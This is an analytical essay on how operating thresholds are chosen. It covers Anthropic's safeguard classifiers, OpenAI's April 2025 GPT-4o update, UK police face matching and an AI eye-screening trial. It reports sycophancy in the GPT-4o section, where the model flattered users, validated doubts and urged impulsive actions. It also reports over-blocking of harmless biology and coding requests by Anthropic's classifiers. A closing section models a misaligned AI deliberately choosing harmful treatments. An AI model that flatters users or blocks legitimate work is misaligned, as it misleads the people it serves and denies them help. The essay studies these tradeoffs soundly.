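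The 85% fall in flagged requests is good evidence that false positives fell. At launch the classifier flagged almost everything in biology, and most people who ask about biology mean no harm, so most of the requests it stopped flagging must be harmless. But the figure is relative, and without the starting rate we can't tell what share of requests the classifier still flags. If it flagged 95% of biology requests at launch, an 85% fall would leave it flagging about 14%, which is much better for users but still about one request in seven.

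The published 85% fall in flagged requests does not measure false negatives. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 biology requests are dangerous, and that the old classifier flagged 95,000 requests and missed one of the dangerous ones. After an 85% fall, the new classifier flags 14,250, whether it misses one dangerous request or 15. If it misses one, the change is a pure improvement, since users get 80,750 fewer fallbacks and nobody is at greater risk. If it misses 15, the change prevents about 5,767 mistaken fallbacks for each additional miss. Someone who fears that a single miss could help to start an epidemic might well reject that exchange, particularly when a fallback still gives the user an answer from a good model.

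Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. "Generally" could mean 99.9% of the time or 90%, and the difference matters greatly for biological weapons. Two of Anthropic's announcements gave a number for the improvement but none for what might have become worse. On 30 June it published a catch rate for one technique without a figure for false positives, and in August it reported a large fall in fallbacks without a catch rate.

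A useful account of the false negatives would give the share of harmful examples that the old and new classifiers missed on the same test set. It would also give the number of examples, because a classifier that catches all of 300 harmful examples could still have a true miss rate of about 1%. It would include attempts by skilled people to disguise harmful requests as ordinary research, since Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to do this. Publishing the examples could help attackers, but publishing the rates would reveal much less.

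The two error rates would also help show whether Anthropic improved the tradeoff with a better classifier or only accepted more risk. Anthropic says the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, but its diagram also shows the boundary moving to let through more requests in the safety margin. Both probably happened, and the 85% combines their effects.

### Fable 5.1

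Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and announced that its cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. In the same post, Anthropic also described the figure as an average of around 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. These are different measures, because interventions include correct ones as well as false positives.

According to the post, interventions fell partly because Anthropic now allows people to use Fable 5.1 to look for security flaws in source code. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times and the new ones 40 times on the same work. If 25 of the 60 interventions that disappeared were for searches Anthropic now allows, only 35 disappeared because the classifier became more accurate. The better classifier helps harmless users without reducing safety. The policy change also gives attackers a more capable tool for finding flaws, which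 Anthropic accepts because it believes searching source code helps defenders more. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, where the source code isn't available, because attackers use that technique more often.

The evidence on missed attacks is better for cybersecurity than it was for biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports the share of harmful cybersecurity examples that the classifiers flagged, which was at the top of the scale. It also reports how often they blocked purely defensive coding, which was significantly less often than Fable 5's safeguards did but more often than Opus 5's. Outsiders can therefore partly assess both missed attacks and wrongly blocked work. But a test on which a classifier catches everything can't show whether a stricter setting would have been safer.

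According to the system card, Fable 5.1 has a wider safety margin because it is better at hacking, yet its safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Both can be true if "wider" means wider than Opus 5's margin, which fits the comparison with Opus 5 in the same passage. Users would see fewer interruptions after moving from Fable 5 but more after moving from Opus 5. Anthropic's 60% figure uses Fable 5, the stricter of those two models, as its baseline.

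Anthropic also began to give different users different settings. Approved life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser biology safeguards, and Anthropic planned a similar arrangement for security professionals. The cost rule supports this approach because a question about a dangerous virus is less likely to be harmful if it comes from a virologist whose identity and employer Anthropic has checked. The system can then answer the virologist without raising the threshold for everyone else. But vetting takes time, and a student or independent researcher may find it harder to qualify than someone at a large company.

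Users disagreed about whether Anthropic had been too cautious. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised Fable 5 but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". thezvi agreed that the classifiers needed to improve quickly, but thought most people should enjoy having a better model in 95% of cases, since the older one was still available for the rest.

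### What is known about Anthropic's choice

Anthropic says it launched the model knowing that the classifiers would block many harmless requests and frustrate people. According to the system card, it put the classifiers' robustness and coverage ahead of their precision because it wanted to make the model available quickly for other uses. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

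No public record shows which options Anthropic's decision-makers saw. They may have compared several thresholds, with estimates of both kinds of error for each, or they may have seen a single recommended setting. The company published its posts afterward to explain the decision to the public, and their wording may differ from that of internal documents. Any claim that framing, a default or a short list of options led Anthropic to its choice would therefore be a guess.

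In its August post, Anthropic presented a delay of weeks or months as the alternative to a very broad classifier. thezvi makes a similar comparison, arguing that the practical alternative to using Opus 4.8 in 5% of cases was using it in all of them. Almost any classifier looks good compared with a delay, because even a biologist whose every question falls back to Opus 4.8 is no worse off than before the launch.

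A classifier that gives scores can be used with many thresholds, so Anthropic could in principle have launched the same classifier at a somewhat looser setting. Whether this would have been wise depends on error rates that Anthropic hasn't published. The August version took weeks of rewriting and retraining, so it was probably not available in June, but the fact that Anthropic later had a better classifier doesn't settle which threshold was right for the June version.

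Commercial pressure may also have influenced the threshold. Goldman notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch. That gave it a reason to want an impressive model on sale soon, and perhaps also a reason to avoid a disaster. Anthropic's explanation mentions neither motive, and nothing published shows that either affected the threshold.

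Outsiders could judge the decision much better if they could read the paper given to the people who made it. The most useful parts would be the thresholds it listed, the estimates of missed attacks and wrongful blocks at each threshold, and the denominators of those estimates. If the paper said only that the chosen setting would affect less than 5% of sessions, the people who approved it may not have realised how little biologists would be able to use the model.

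## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: measured gains against testers' doubts

OpenAI has revealed more than Anthropic about what its decision-makers knew before a launch, because the launch went wrong. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, which is known as *sycophancy*. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. More seriously, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

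OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Altman announced on Tuesday that free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would hopefully get it later that day.

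### What the decision-makers knew

OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence about how good the update was. *Offline evaluations* test a model on fixed sets of tasks, such as maths and coding problems. An *A/B test* compares the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. The third kind is what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff spend time talking to the model.

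The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tested several candidates on users and that one, known internally as HH, stood out. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. But some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update, despite the good results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Put that way, the burden of proof fell on the testers, as it had on Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks.

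The two accounts differ on how clearly testers identified the problem. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team's discussion was never included in the formal test results. In that case, the decision-makers had a much vaguer warning than the team could have given them.

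### A known risk without a test

None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company knew about the risk. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, included an instruction not to flatter users. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the launch process. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

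A list of test results leaves out risks that nobody tested, so a reviewer can easily take good results as evidence that the model has no serious faults. OpenAI could have listed each behaviour the Model Spec discourages and noted whether a launch test covered it. The entry for sycophancy would have been "not tested", which is more informative than no entry.

A test would have been enough only if a bad result could stop the launch. The safety evaluations that could stop a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI had also dropped mass manipulation from its pre-release checks ten days before the launch. The old checks might have missed the problem anyway, because flattering individual users is different from mass manipulation.

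The A/B test could not fill the gap, because it measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded. OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*, which scores a model's answers and makes the model more likely to write answers that score well. This update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings, along with users' preferences between answers and how much they used the model. If people like flattery, training on their ratings makes a model more flattering, which then improves its A/B results.

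Most users may in fact have liked HH, as the A/B test indicated. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and others may have enjoyed the flattery. Some people were so attached to GPT-4o that they objected when OpenAI retired it in 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that they disliked its successor partly because its guardrails discouraged such relationships. But short-term feedback can miss harm, because a person can like every flattering answer and still be worse off after a month of them. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

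### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

The testers' doubts may have counted for so little because nobody could tell how bad "slightly off" was. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) argues that a quality has less influence on a decision when people have nothing to compare it with. He asked 202 students how much they would pay for CD players. One player held five discs and had 0.003% distortion, while the other held 20 and had 0.01%. Some students priced both players and others priced only one. Hsee told all of them that less distortion meant better sound, and in half of the questionnaire versions he added that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%.

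Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices:

| | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| Students priced both players, no range given | $228 | $204 |
| Students priced one player, no range given | $212 | $256 |
| Students priced both players, range given | $222 | $186 |
| Students priced one player, range given | $222 | $177 |

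When students saw only one player and weren't told the range of distortion ratings, those shown the 20-disc player would pay more than those shown the other one. They had some idea whether 20 discs was a lot, but not whether 0.01% distortion was bad. Students who saw both players or knew the range would pay more for the one with better sound.

An A/B result is easier to judge than a tester's impression, because anything above 50% means more people prefer the new version. OpenAI could have given the testers' doubts a similar reference point by asking them how HH compared with each of the five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness it had released since May 2024. Even with so few updates, a complaint about one in five would mean more than a complaint about every one. OpenAI could also have shown the decision-makers pairs of answers to the same question, one from the old model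 and one from HH, so they could judge the flattery for themselves.

The experiment fits the case only loosely. Hsee's students knew the exact distortion figure but couldn't tell whether it was good, whereas OpenAI had no figure for sycophancy. OpenAI was also comparing HH with an existing model, and hard-to-judge qualities should count for more when two options are compared. However, the A/B test compared the two models only on what users liked and did.

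### Choosing and matching

In 1988, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described the *prominence effect* in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. People give more weight to the quality they consider most important when they choose between two options than when they do a *matching* task. In matching, they fill in a missing value to make the options equally attractive, such as how low the price of a riskier medical treatment would have to be to make up for the extra risk.

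*The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment with 1,348 people, some from the Swedish public and some international experts on setting priorities in health care. Participants first indicated that they found two treatments equally good, one with a lower health risk and one with a lower cost. When they then had to choose, the treatment with the lower health risk won 92% of the public's choices and 84% of the experts'. If they had really been indifferent, they would have had no reason to prefer it so strongly. One explanation is that people look for a reason they can defend, and "it's safer" is easier to defend than "it's cheaper".

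The prominence effect could explain OpenAI's decision if the decision-makers considered users' approval the most important quality. But if they considered safety most important, the effect should have favoured the testers, as it favoured health over cost. OpenAI treated the doubts as a question of personality and tone, which may have made them less prominent than a safety concern would have been. This is speculation, and it's easy to assume in hindsight that whichever quality was chosen must have been the prominent one.

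A matching question before the launch would have provided better evidence. OpenAI could have asked its decision-makers how large a gain in user preference would make up for its testers' sense that the model was slightly off. If they had named a larger gain than the A/B test showed and then launched anyway, prominence would be a plausible explanation.

### Commercial incentives and large samples

A simpler explanation for the decision may be that OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success by April 2025, and HH made users more likely to return daily. The quick rollback isn't good evidence against this explanation, because public ridicule was also bad for business.

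Incentives may also have determined what was easy to judge. A company that cares about how often users return will measure that well, and may take longer to develop a test that would mainly delay popular updates. Decision-makers could then weigh the available evidence honestly and still favour updates that increase usage.

Trusting the A/B test could also have been statistically sound, since a few testers may just dislike a new style, while an average over many users depends little on any one person's taste. But a larger sample reduces only random error. If users like flattery, testing ten times as many of them measures that preference more precisely but doesn't remove its effect on the result.

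Invented figures can illustrate how a company could weigh testers' doubts against A/B test results. Suppose that one update in 20 is seriously sycophantic, so the odds are 1 to 19. Testers find 80% of sycophantic updates and 30% of other updates slightly off, so their doubts multiply the odds by about 2.7. Sycophantic updates win 90% of their A/B tests and other updates win 60%, so a win multiplies the odds by another 1.5. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds rise to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. To minimize expected harm, the company should hold the update back if releasing a sycophantic model is more than 4.75 times as bad as a needless delay.

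In this example, winning the A/B test makes sycophancy more likely, though it is evidence against faults that users would dislike, such as worse coding. The probability also depends on how often the testers complain. If they found 80% of all updates slightly off, their doubts would be uninformative and the probability would be only about 7%. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers had raised doubts before. It was able to reverse a bad update within days, which reduces the harm from a mistake, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days affected many people.

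### Telling the explanations apart

OpenAI could test these explanations by giving the evidence on an old update to staff who don't know what happened to it, and changing one thing at a time. Each explanation predicts that a different change would make them more likely to hold the update back:

| If the update went ahead because | Staff should hold it back more often when |
|---|---|
| The doubts were hard to judge | The same testers' ratings of earlier updates appear beside them |
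| The doubts concerned a less prominent quality | The report lists them as a safety issue |
| Decision-makers trusted the larger sample | Hundreds of testers report the same doubts |
| Decision-makers wanted more usage | The update no longer increases usage |

More than one of these changes could work, because the explanations don't exclude each other. Such an exercise would test the role of commercial incentives least well, since the staff would have no revenue at stake. Real launches would be better evidence, especially the launch of a model that raised usage but did badly on a sycophancy test.

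### What OpenAI changed

In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

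The rollback did not end the problem. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, and it was, compared with HH. But Altman said "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They don't attribute these cases to HH, which was the default for only a few days.

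OpenAI sped up its work on sycophancy tests after April, and the GPT-5 model it released in August was less validating. This suggests that OpenAI had become willing to give up some appeal for safety, though reports of users in distress had also given it reason to act. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year's end. By then customers could choose among several personalities, as OpenAI had promised in April.

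In December Altman declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that he was putting ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of more ambitious research. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, he also wanted "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had contributed to the problem in April. OpenAI may still have kept its new rules, because it could train on users' ratings and hold back any model that failed a sycophancy test.

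Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches over testers' doubts, since the public may never hear of an update OpenAI holds back. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company began working with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026 to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. If these outside organisations' access extends to launch reviews, they could count how often testers objected to an update and how often OpenAI released it anyway.

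## Public authorities setting thresholds for face matching and eye screening

OpenAI had no agreed rule for weighing its testers' doubts, so it had to decide how much they counted after seeing the good results. Public authorities can face the same problem. British police chiefs raised a face-matching threshold in 2024, then reversed the decision a month later when forces complained that it produced fewer investigative leads. By contrast, researchers running the trial behind the first autonomous AI test for diabetic eye disease in the United States set the minimum acceptable performance before they tested anyone.

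### Searching the Police National Database

UK police can compare a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from CCTV, with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The software scores how similar the picture is to each photograph and lists the closest ones that score above a *face-match threshold*. A trained operator examines the list, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says police run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

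The tradeoff is much the same as with a refusal threshold, although this threshold applies to similarity rather than estimated risk. A high threshold makes the software leave out some photographs of the right person, while a low one makes it list people who only look similar and who may become suspects.

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to test the software. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches that compared pictures of 401 volunteers with a database of about 180,000 photographs. In 3,513 searches the volunteer was in the database, so the software should have found them. Anyone it returned in the other 3,914 searches was a false positive, because the volunteer was not in the database.

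| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned, all volunteers | Wrong person returned, white women | Wrong person returned, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women. At 0.70 it was about five times as high, but the gap between the two rates grew from about 10 percentage points to 57. Someone who compared only the ratios would conclude that 0.70 was the fairer setting, although it returned the wrong person far more often for both groups. The exact ratio at 0.80 means little, because the rate for white women probably comes from about one mistaken search. The difference between white volunteers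 and Black and Asian volunteers as a whole was statistically significant.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but made the software's miss rates differ more between racial groups. At that threshold, the software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers. Misses mainly harm the police and victims of crime, while false positives harm people whose photographs are in the database.

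### The threshold goes up and comes down

The Home Office received the first findings in March 2024, and its ministers learned of the bias that October, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs learned of it in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the UK's police forces, then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias.

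The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once-effective tactic now gave them little, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month. In documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the NPCC acknowledged that the change had significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, but said it had also significantly harmed operational effectiveness.

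Few people outside the police and the Home Office could have challenged the reversal, because the findings were not published until December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, said the technology had gone into use without adequate safeguards.

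The Home Office and the NPCC also refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The *Summary* says that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's operational setting, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, based on the NPL's results. It gives no figure for false positives and says only that the software is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Anthropic's customers were similarly given a figure for the benefit but only a verbal description of the harm when the company announced its stricter classifier.

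Wilding and Boffey describe only the old setting and the higher one, but the NPL's results suggest that a setting in between was worth considering. Moving from 0.80 to 0.85 lowered the share of correct matches found by 1.6 percentage points and the false positive rate by 2.5 points. Moving on to 0.90 lowered the share of correct matches found by another 5.5 points and removed only the last 0.2 points of false positives.

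Those rates don't transfer directly to police work. The volunteers' pictures were mostly clear, while CCTV stills are often blurred or taken from above. The police database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. Computer Weekly reports an NPL test of a different system, in which a watchlist ten times as long produced ten times as many false matches. If false matches grew the same way here, a false positive rate of 0.2% would become roughly 20%. The real rate could be much lower, because the test database was split equally between women and men and among three ethnic groups, and the police database probably isn't.

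### What a fall from 56% to 14% leaves out

A "possible match" is any search that returns at least one face. The search may return the right person, a stranger or several strangers. A fall in possible matches can therefore mean that police lost many correct identifications or mostly false leads. The invented figures below show two ways 1,000 searches could produce the same fall.

| Result of 1,000 searches | Mostly false leads: before | Mostly false leads: after | Mostly correct: before | Mostly correct: after |
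|---|---|---|---|---|
| List includes the right person | 150 | 135 | 500 | 135 |
| List has only wrong people | 410 | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| Searches with a possible match | 560 | 140 | 560 | 140 |

The police chiefs' two percentages are consistent with most of the leads being false or with most being correct. If most were false, police using the higher threshold lose 15 correct identifications and avoid 405 lists of strangers, so it is the better setting unless losing an identification is more than 27 times as bad as producing such a list. If most were correct, they lose 365 identifications and avoid only 55 such lists, so the higher threshold is better only if a list of strangers is more than about 6.6 times as bad as a lost identification.

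Police could compare the two thresholds fairly by rerunning old searches at both, using cases in which they later learned who the person was. They should choose cases solved by other means, such as fingerprints or DNA. Cases solved through face matching would favour the old threshold, because they are in the sample only if the old threshold found the right person. For searches where the person wasn't in the database, police would count how often each threshold returned somebody.

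Authorities would also need to know what happens after the search. Someone wrongly matched suffers much less if the operator rejects the match in five seconds than if the police visit them. A useful record would show how many innocent people were still considered possible matches after each stage of review, broken down by ethnicity, sex and age. It would also show how many suspects police found in other ways when a search returned nobody, because a missed match is less harmful if an officer recognises the suspect the next day.

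Nobody seems to have these figures. When a member of parliament asked in January 2026 for an estimate of misidentifications, the minister gave none. According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police questioned after a wrong match. A letter published by the UK Parliament includes questions to the Home Office about how it tracks wrongful arrests and whether police may use settings at which the bias is significant.

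### Inspections and new rules in 2026

The Home Office's main defence of the lower threshold is that trained people check every match. The NPL did not test those checks, but the police inspectorate has since examined them. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, summarises the inspectorate's findings. Officers sometimes relied on possible matches without enough other checks, and forces did not always record their searches. Some forces also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which exposed more people to false matches.

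The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The figure in the NPCC documents is 56%, but the two counts may cover different databases or settings, so the difference doesn't show that police lowered the threshold again. It also doesn't show that searches became more successful.

The police still set their own threshold for face matching. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a chief constable sets it for all forces on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), and the Home Office issues no guidance on it. The police therefore feel it directly when they lose leads, but people the software wrongly lists as possible matches may never find out.

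The government has promised new software and new rules. The existing software dates from 2020, and its maker has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that it expected a replacement to be in use in 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) says forces will be able to adopt it from 2027.

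The two announcements also describe the replacement differently. In December 2025, the *Summary* said that police could use it "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". By November 2026 the Home Office was calling it "without bias". Under the first description, the replacement may still be biased at other settings, as the current software is. Someone who read only the second might not think to ask which setting police will use.

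The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes an independent body that can monitor police and enforce standards. The government also wants independent tests for bias. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asks who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable and how national technical standards will emerge. If the law requires a test without saying what counts as passing, police will again have to decide what counts after they know what they would lose with a stricter setting.

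### A standard fixed before the trial

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and doctors can often prevent blindness if they find the damage early. IDx-DR is an AI system that analyzes photographs of both eyes without a specialist reading the images. The result is a recommendation either to refer the patient to an eye doctor or to test again in 12 months.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. Clinic staff took the photographs after a short training course. A specialist reading centre judged each patient's eyes from more detailed images, without seeing the AI's result. The developers had locked the software before the trial, so they could not adjust its threshold to suit the trial's patients.

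The protocol set minimums for *sensitivity*, the share of people with more than mild disease whom the system flags, and *specificity*, the share of everyone else whom it does not flag.

| | Minimum set in advance | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The system passed on both measures, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018. The trial doesn't prove that its true sensitivity is above 85%, since the interval extends down to 81.8%. The system caught 173 of the 198 patients with the disease, and it would have had to catch about 180 to put the whole interval above 85%. A standard set in advance therefore needs to state whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval must exceed the minimum, because people who want a device approved will prefer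 the easier reading once they have seen the results.

The FDA's regulation for this type of software requires manufacturers to report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals and to test the device under the conditions in which clinics will use it. It does not require devices to meet the trial's minimums or any other numerical threshold, so a later device can have a different operating point if the manufacturer can justify it.

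### What advance commitment prevents and what it costs

Setting the pass mark in advance makes it harder to move once people know who gains and who loses. If IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of only 83%, its makers would have had a strong incentive to argue that 83% was good enough, and they might have believed it. But they would have had to explain why they had set a higher mark in the protocol before the trial.

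Locking the threshold before the trial prevents a developer from trying 40 thresholds on the trial's own patients and picking the one that does best. Some of that threshold's success would be due to luck and wouldn't carry over to other patients.

The police chiefs could have made a similar commitment when they raised the face-match threshold, by agreeing to restore the old setting only if correct identifications fell by more than a stated number. The fall from 56% to 14% would then not have been enough to trigger the reversal, and forces that wanted the old threshold back would have had to count correct identifications.

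But an advance standard can also lock in a bad number. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, and that two devices face the minimums from the eye trial:

| | Device 1 | Device 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84% | 86% |
| Specificity | 99% | 83% |
| Cases missed | 16 | 14 |
| Healthy people referred | 9 | 153 |
| Meets both minimums | No | Yes |

Device 2 passes and Device 1 fails, though Device 2 prevents only two more misses and refers 144 more healthy people, or 72 for each miss prevented. The extra referrals may be justified if specialists have time to spare and a missed patient is likely to go blind, but they may not be where waiting lists are long, because they delay treatment for people who need it. An authority cannot weigh one error against the other by setting two separate minimums, so it should first work out what ratio between the errors those minimums imply.

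Conditions can also change after the standard is set. About 24% of the patients with usable results in the eye trial had the disease, partly because the researchers had recruited extra high-risk patients. At that rate, about 73% of the system's referrals were correct. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, only about 48% would be correct, even if the system's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The harm from a miss also varies locally, because it depends on whether the patient returns in 12 months for another chance at detection.

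The police forces' complaints may also have been justified. If they really had lost hundreds of correct identifications because of the higher threshold, a strict commitment would have kept a harmful setting in place and harmed some victims of serious crime. Changing a threshold in response to new evidence is sensible, but readers cannot tell from the published figures whether the police chiefs behind the 2024 reversal were responding to a loss of correct identifications or only to shorter lists.

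One solution is to commit in advance to how a standard may change. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe each intended change, the tests it must pass and the risks it could create. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, while most other significant changes need a fresh review. This lets manufacturers improve a device without letting them set the pass mark for each new version afterwards.

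Police could adopt a similar plan for the replacement software before using it. The plan could state the starting threshold, the highest acceptable false positive rate for each group, the length of a trial period and the number of correct identifications that would justify a change. It would work best if someone outside the police held a copy, because police could set aside a threshold that only they knew about as easily as Mulloy repeatedly waived the launch constraint before the Challenger accident.

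## Who should choose the operating point

British police chiefs restored their old face-matching threshold in 2024. They had the authority to choose it, but the people the software wrongly lists as possible matches did not. Better figures might have changed the chiefs' decision, but not who was entitled to make it. Whether the chiefs were the right people to decide depends partly on what kind of decision it was.

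### Finding the frontier and weighting its goals

Engineers can calculate that moving from setting A to setting B in the screening example causes 388 more wrongful blocks for each miss prevented. Better tests would make that figure more accurate, but they won't settle whether a miss is 388 times as bad as a wrongful block, because that is a value judgment. An engineer has no more authority on that question than a biologist whose requests the system blocks.

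The two tasks overlap, because somebody has to decide what to measure. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so its frontier left out a quality that turned out to matter a great deal. Still, separating them shows which disagreements more evidence could resolve.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) applies the idea of a frontier to the decision whether to trust an AI at all. In its model, a designer must decide which patients get a treatment that helps some people and harms others. Treating a patient who benefits scores 1, treating one who doesn't scores −1, and not treating scores 0. The designer can let an AI pick the patients, but doesn't know whether the AI is aligned and shares the designer's goal, or misaligned, which here means it has the opposite goal. The designer controls the share of patients the AI must treat and how much the AI's information can reveal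 about who will benefit.

Every arrangement has a best-case score, with an aligned AI and the most useful information possible, and a worst-case score, with a misaligned AI and circumstances that help it do harm. The designer divides weight between the two scores and picks the arrangement with the highest weighted total. The weight on the worst case expresses how cautious the designer is, not an estimate of the probability that the AI is misaligned.

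In one of Fudenberg and Liang's examples, a treatment helps four ninths of patients, and an AI with unlimited information treats exactly that share. An aligned AI picks everybody who benefits and scores 0.444, while a misaligned AI picks only people who don't benefit and scores −0.444. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when information is unrestricted and the designer adjusts only the treatment rates, any gain in the aligned AI's score always comes with an equal loss in the misaligned AI's score. A designer should then ignore the AI if they put more than half the weight on the worst case, and use it fully if they put less than half.

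Limiting the AI's information improves the tradeoff between safety and performance. Suppose the designer gives the AI only information that can identify patients who are certain to benefit, but can never show that a patient's chance of benefiting is below one third. Only a sixth of patients can then be identified, so the designer has the AI treat a sixth. The worst a misaligned AI can do is pick patients with a one-in-three chance of benefiting.

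| | Treat nobody | Unlimited information, treat 4/9 | Limited information, treat 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0 | 0.444 | 0.167 |
| Worst case | 0 | −0.444 | −0.056 |
| Total with 40% weight on the worst case | 0 | 0.089 | 0.078 |
| Total with 62.5% weight on the worst case | 0 | −0.111 | 0.028 |

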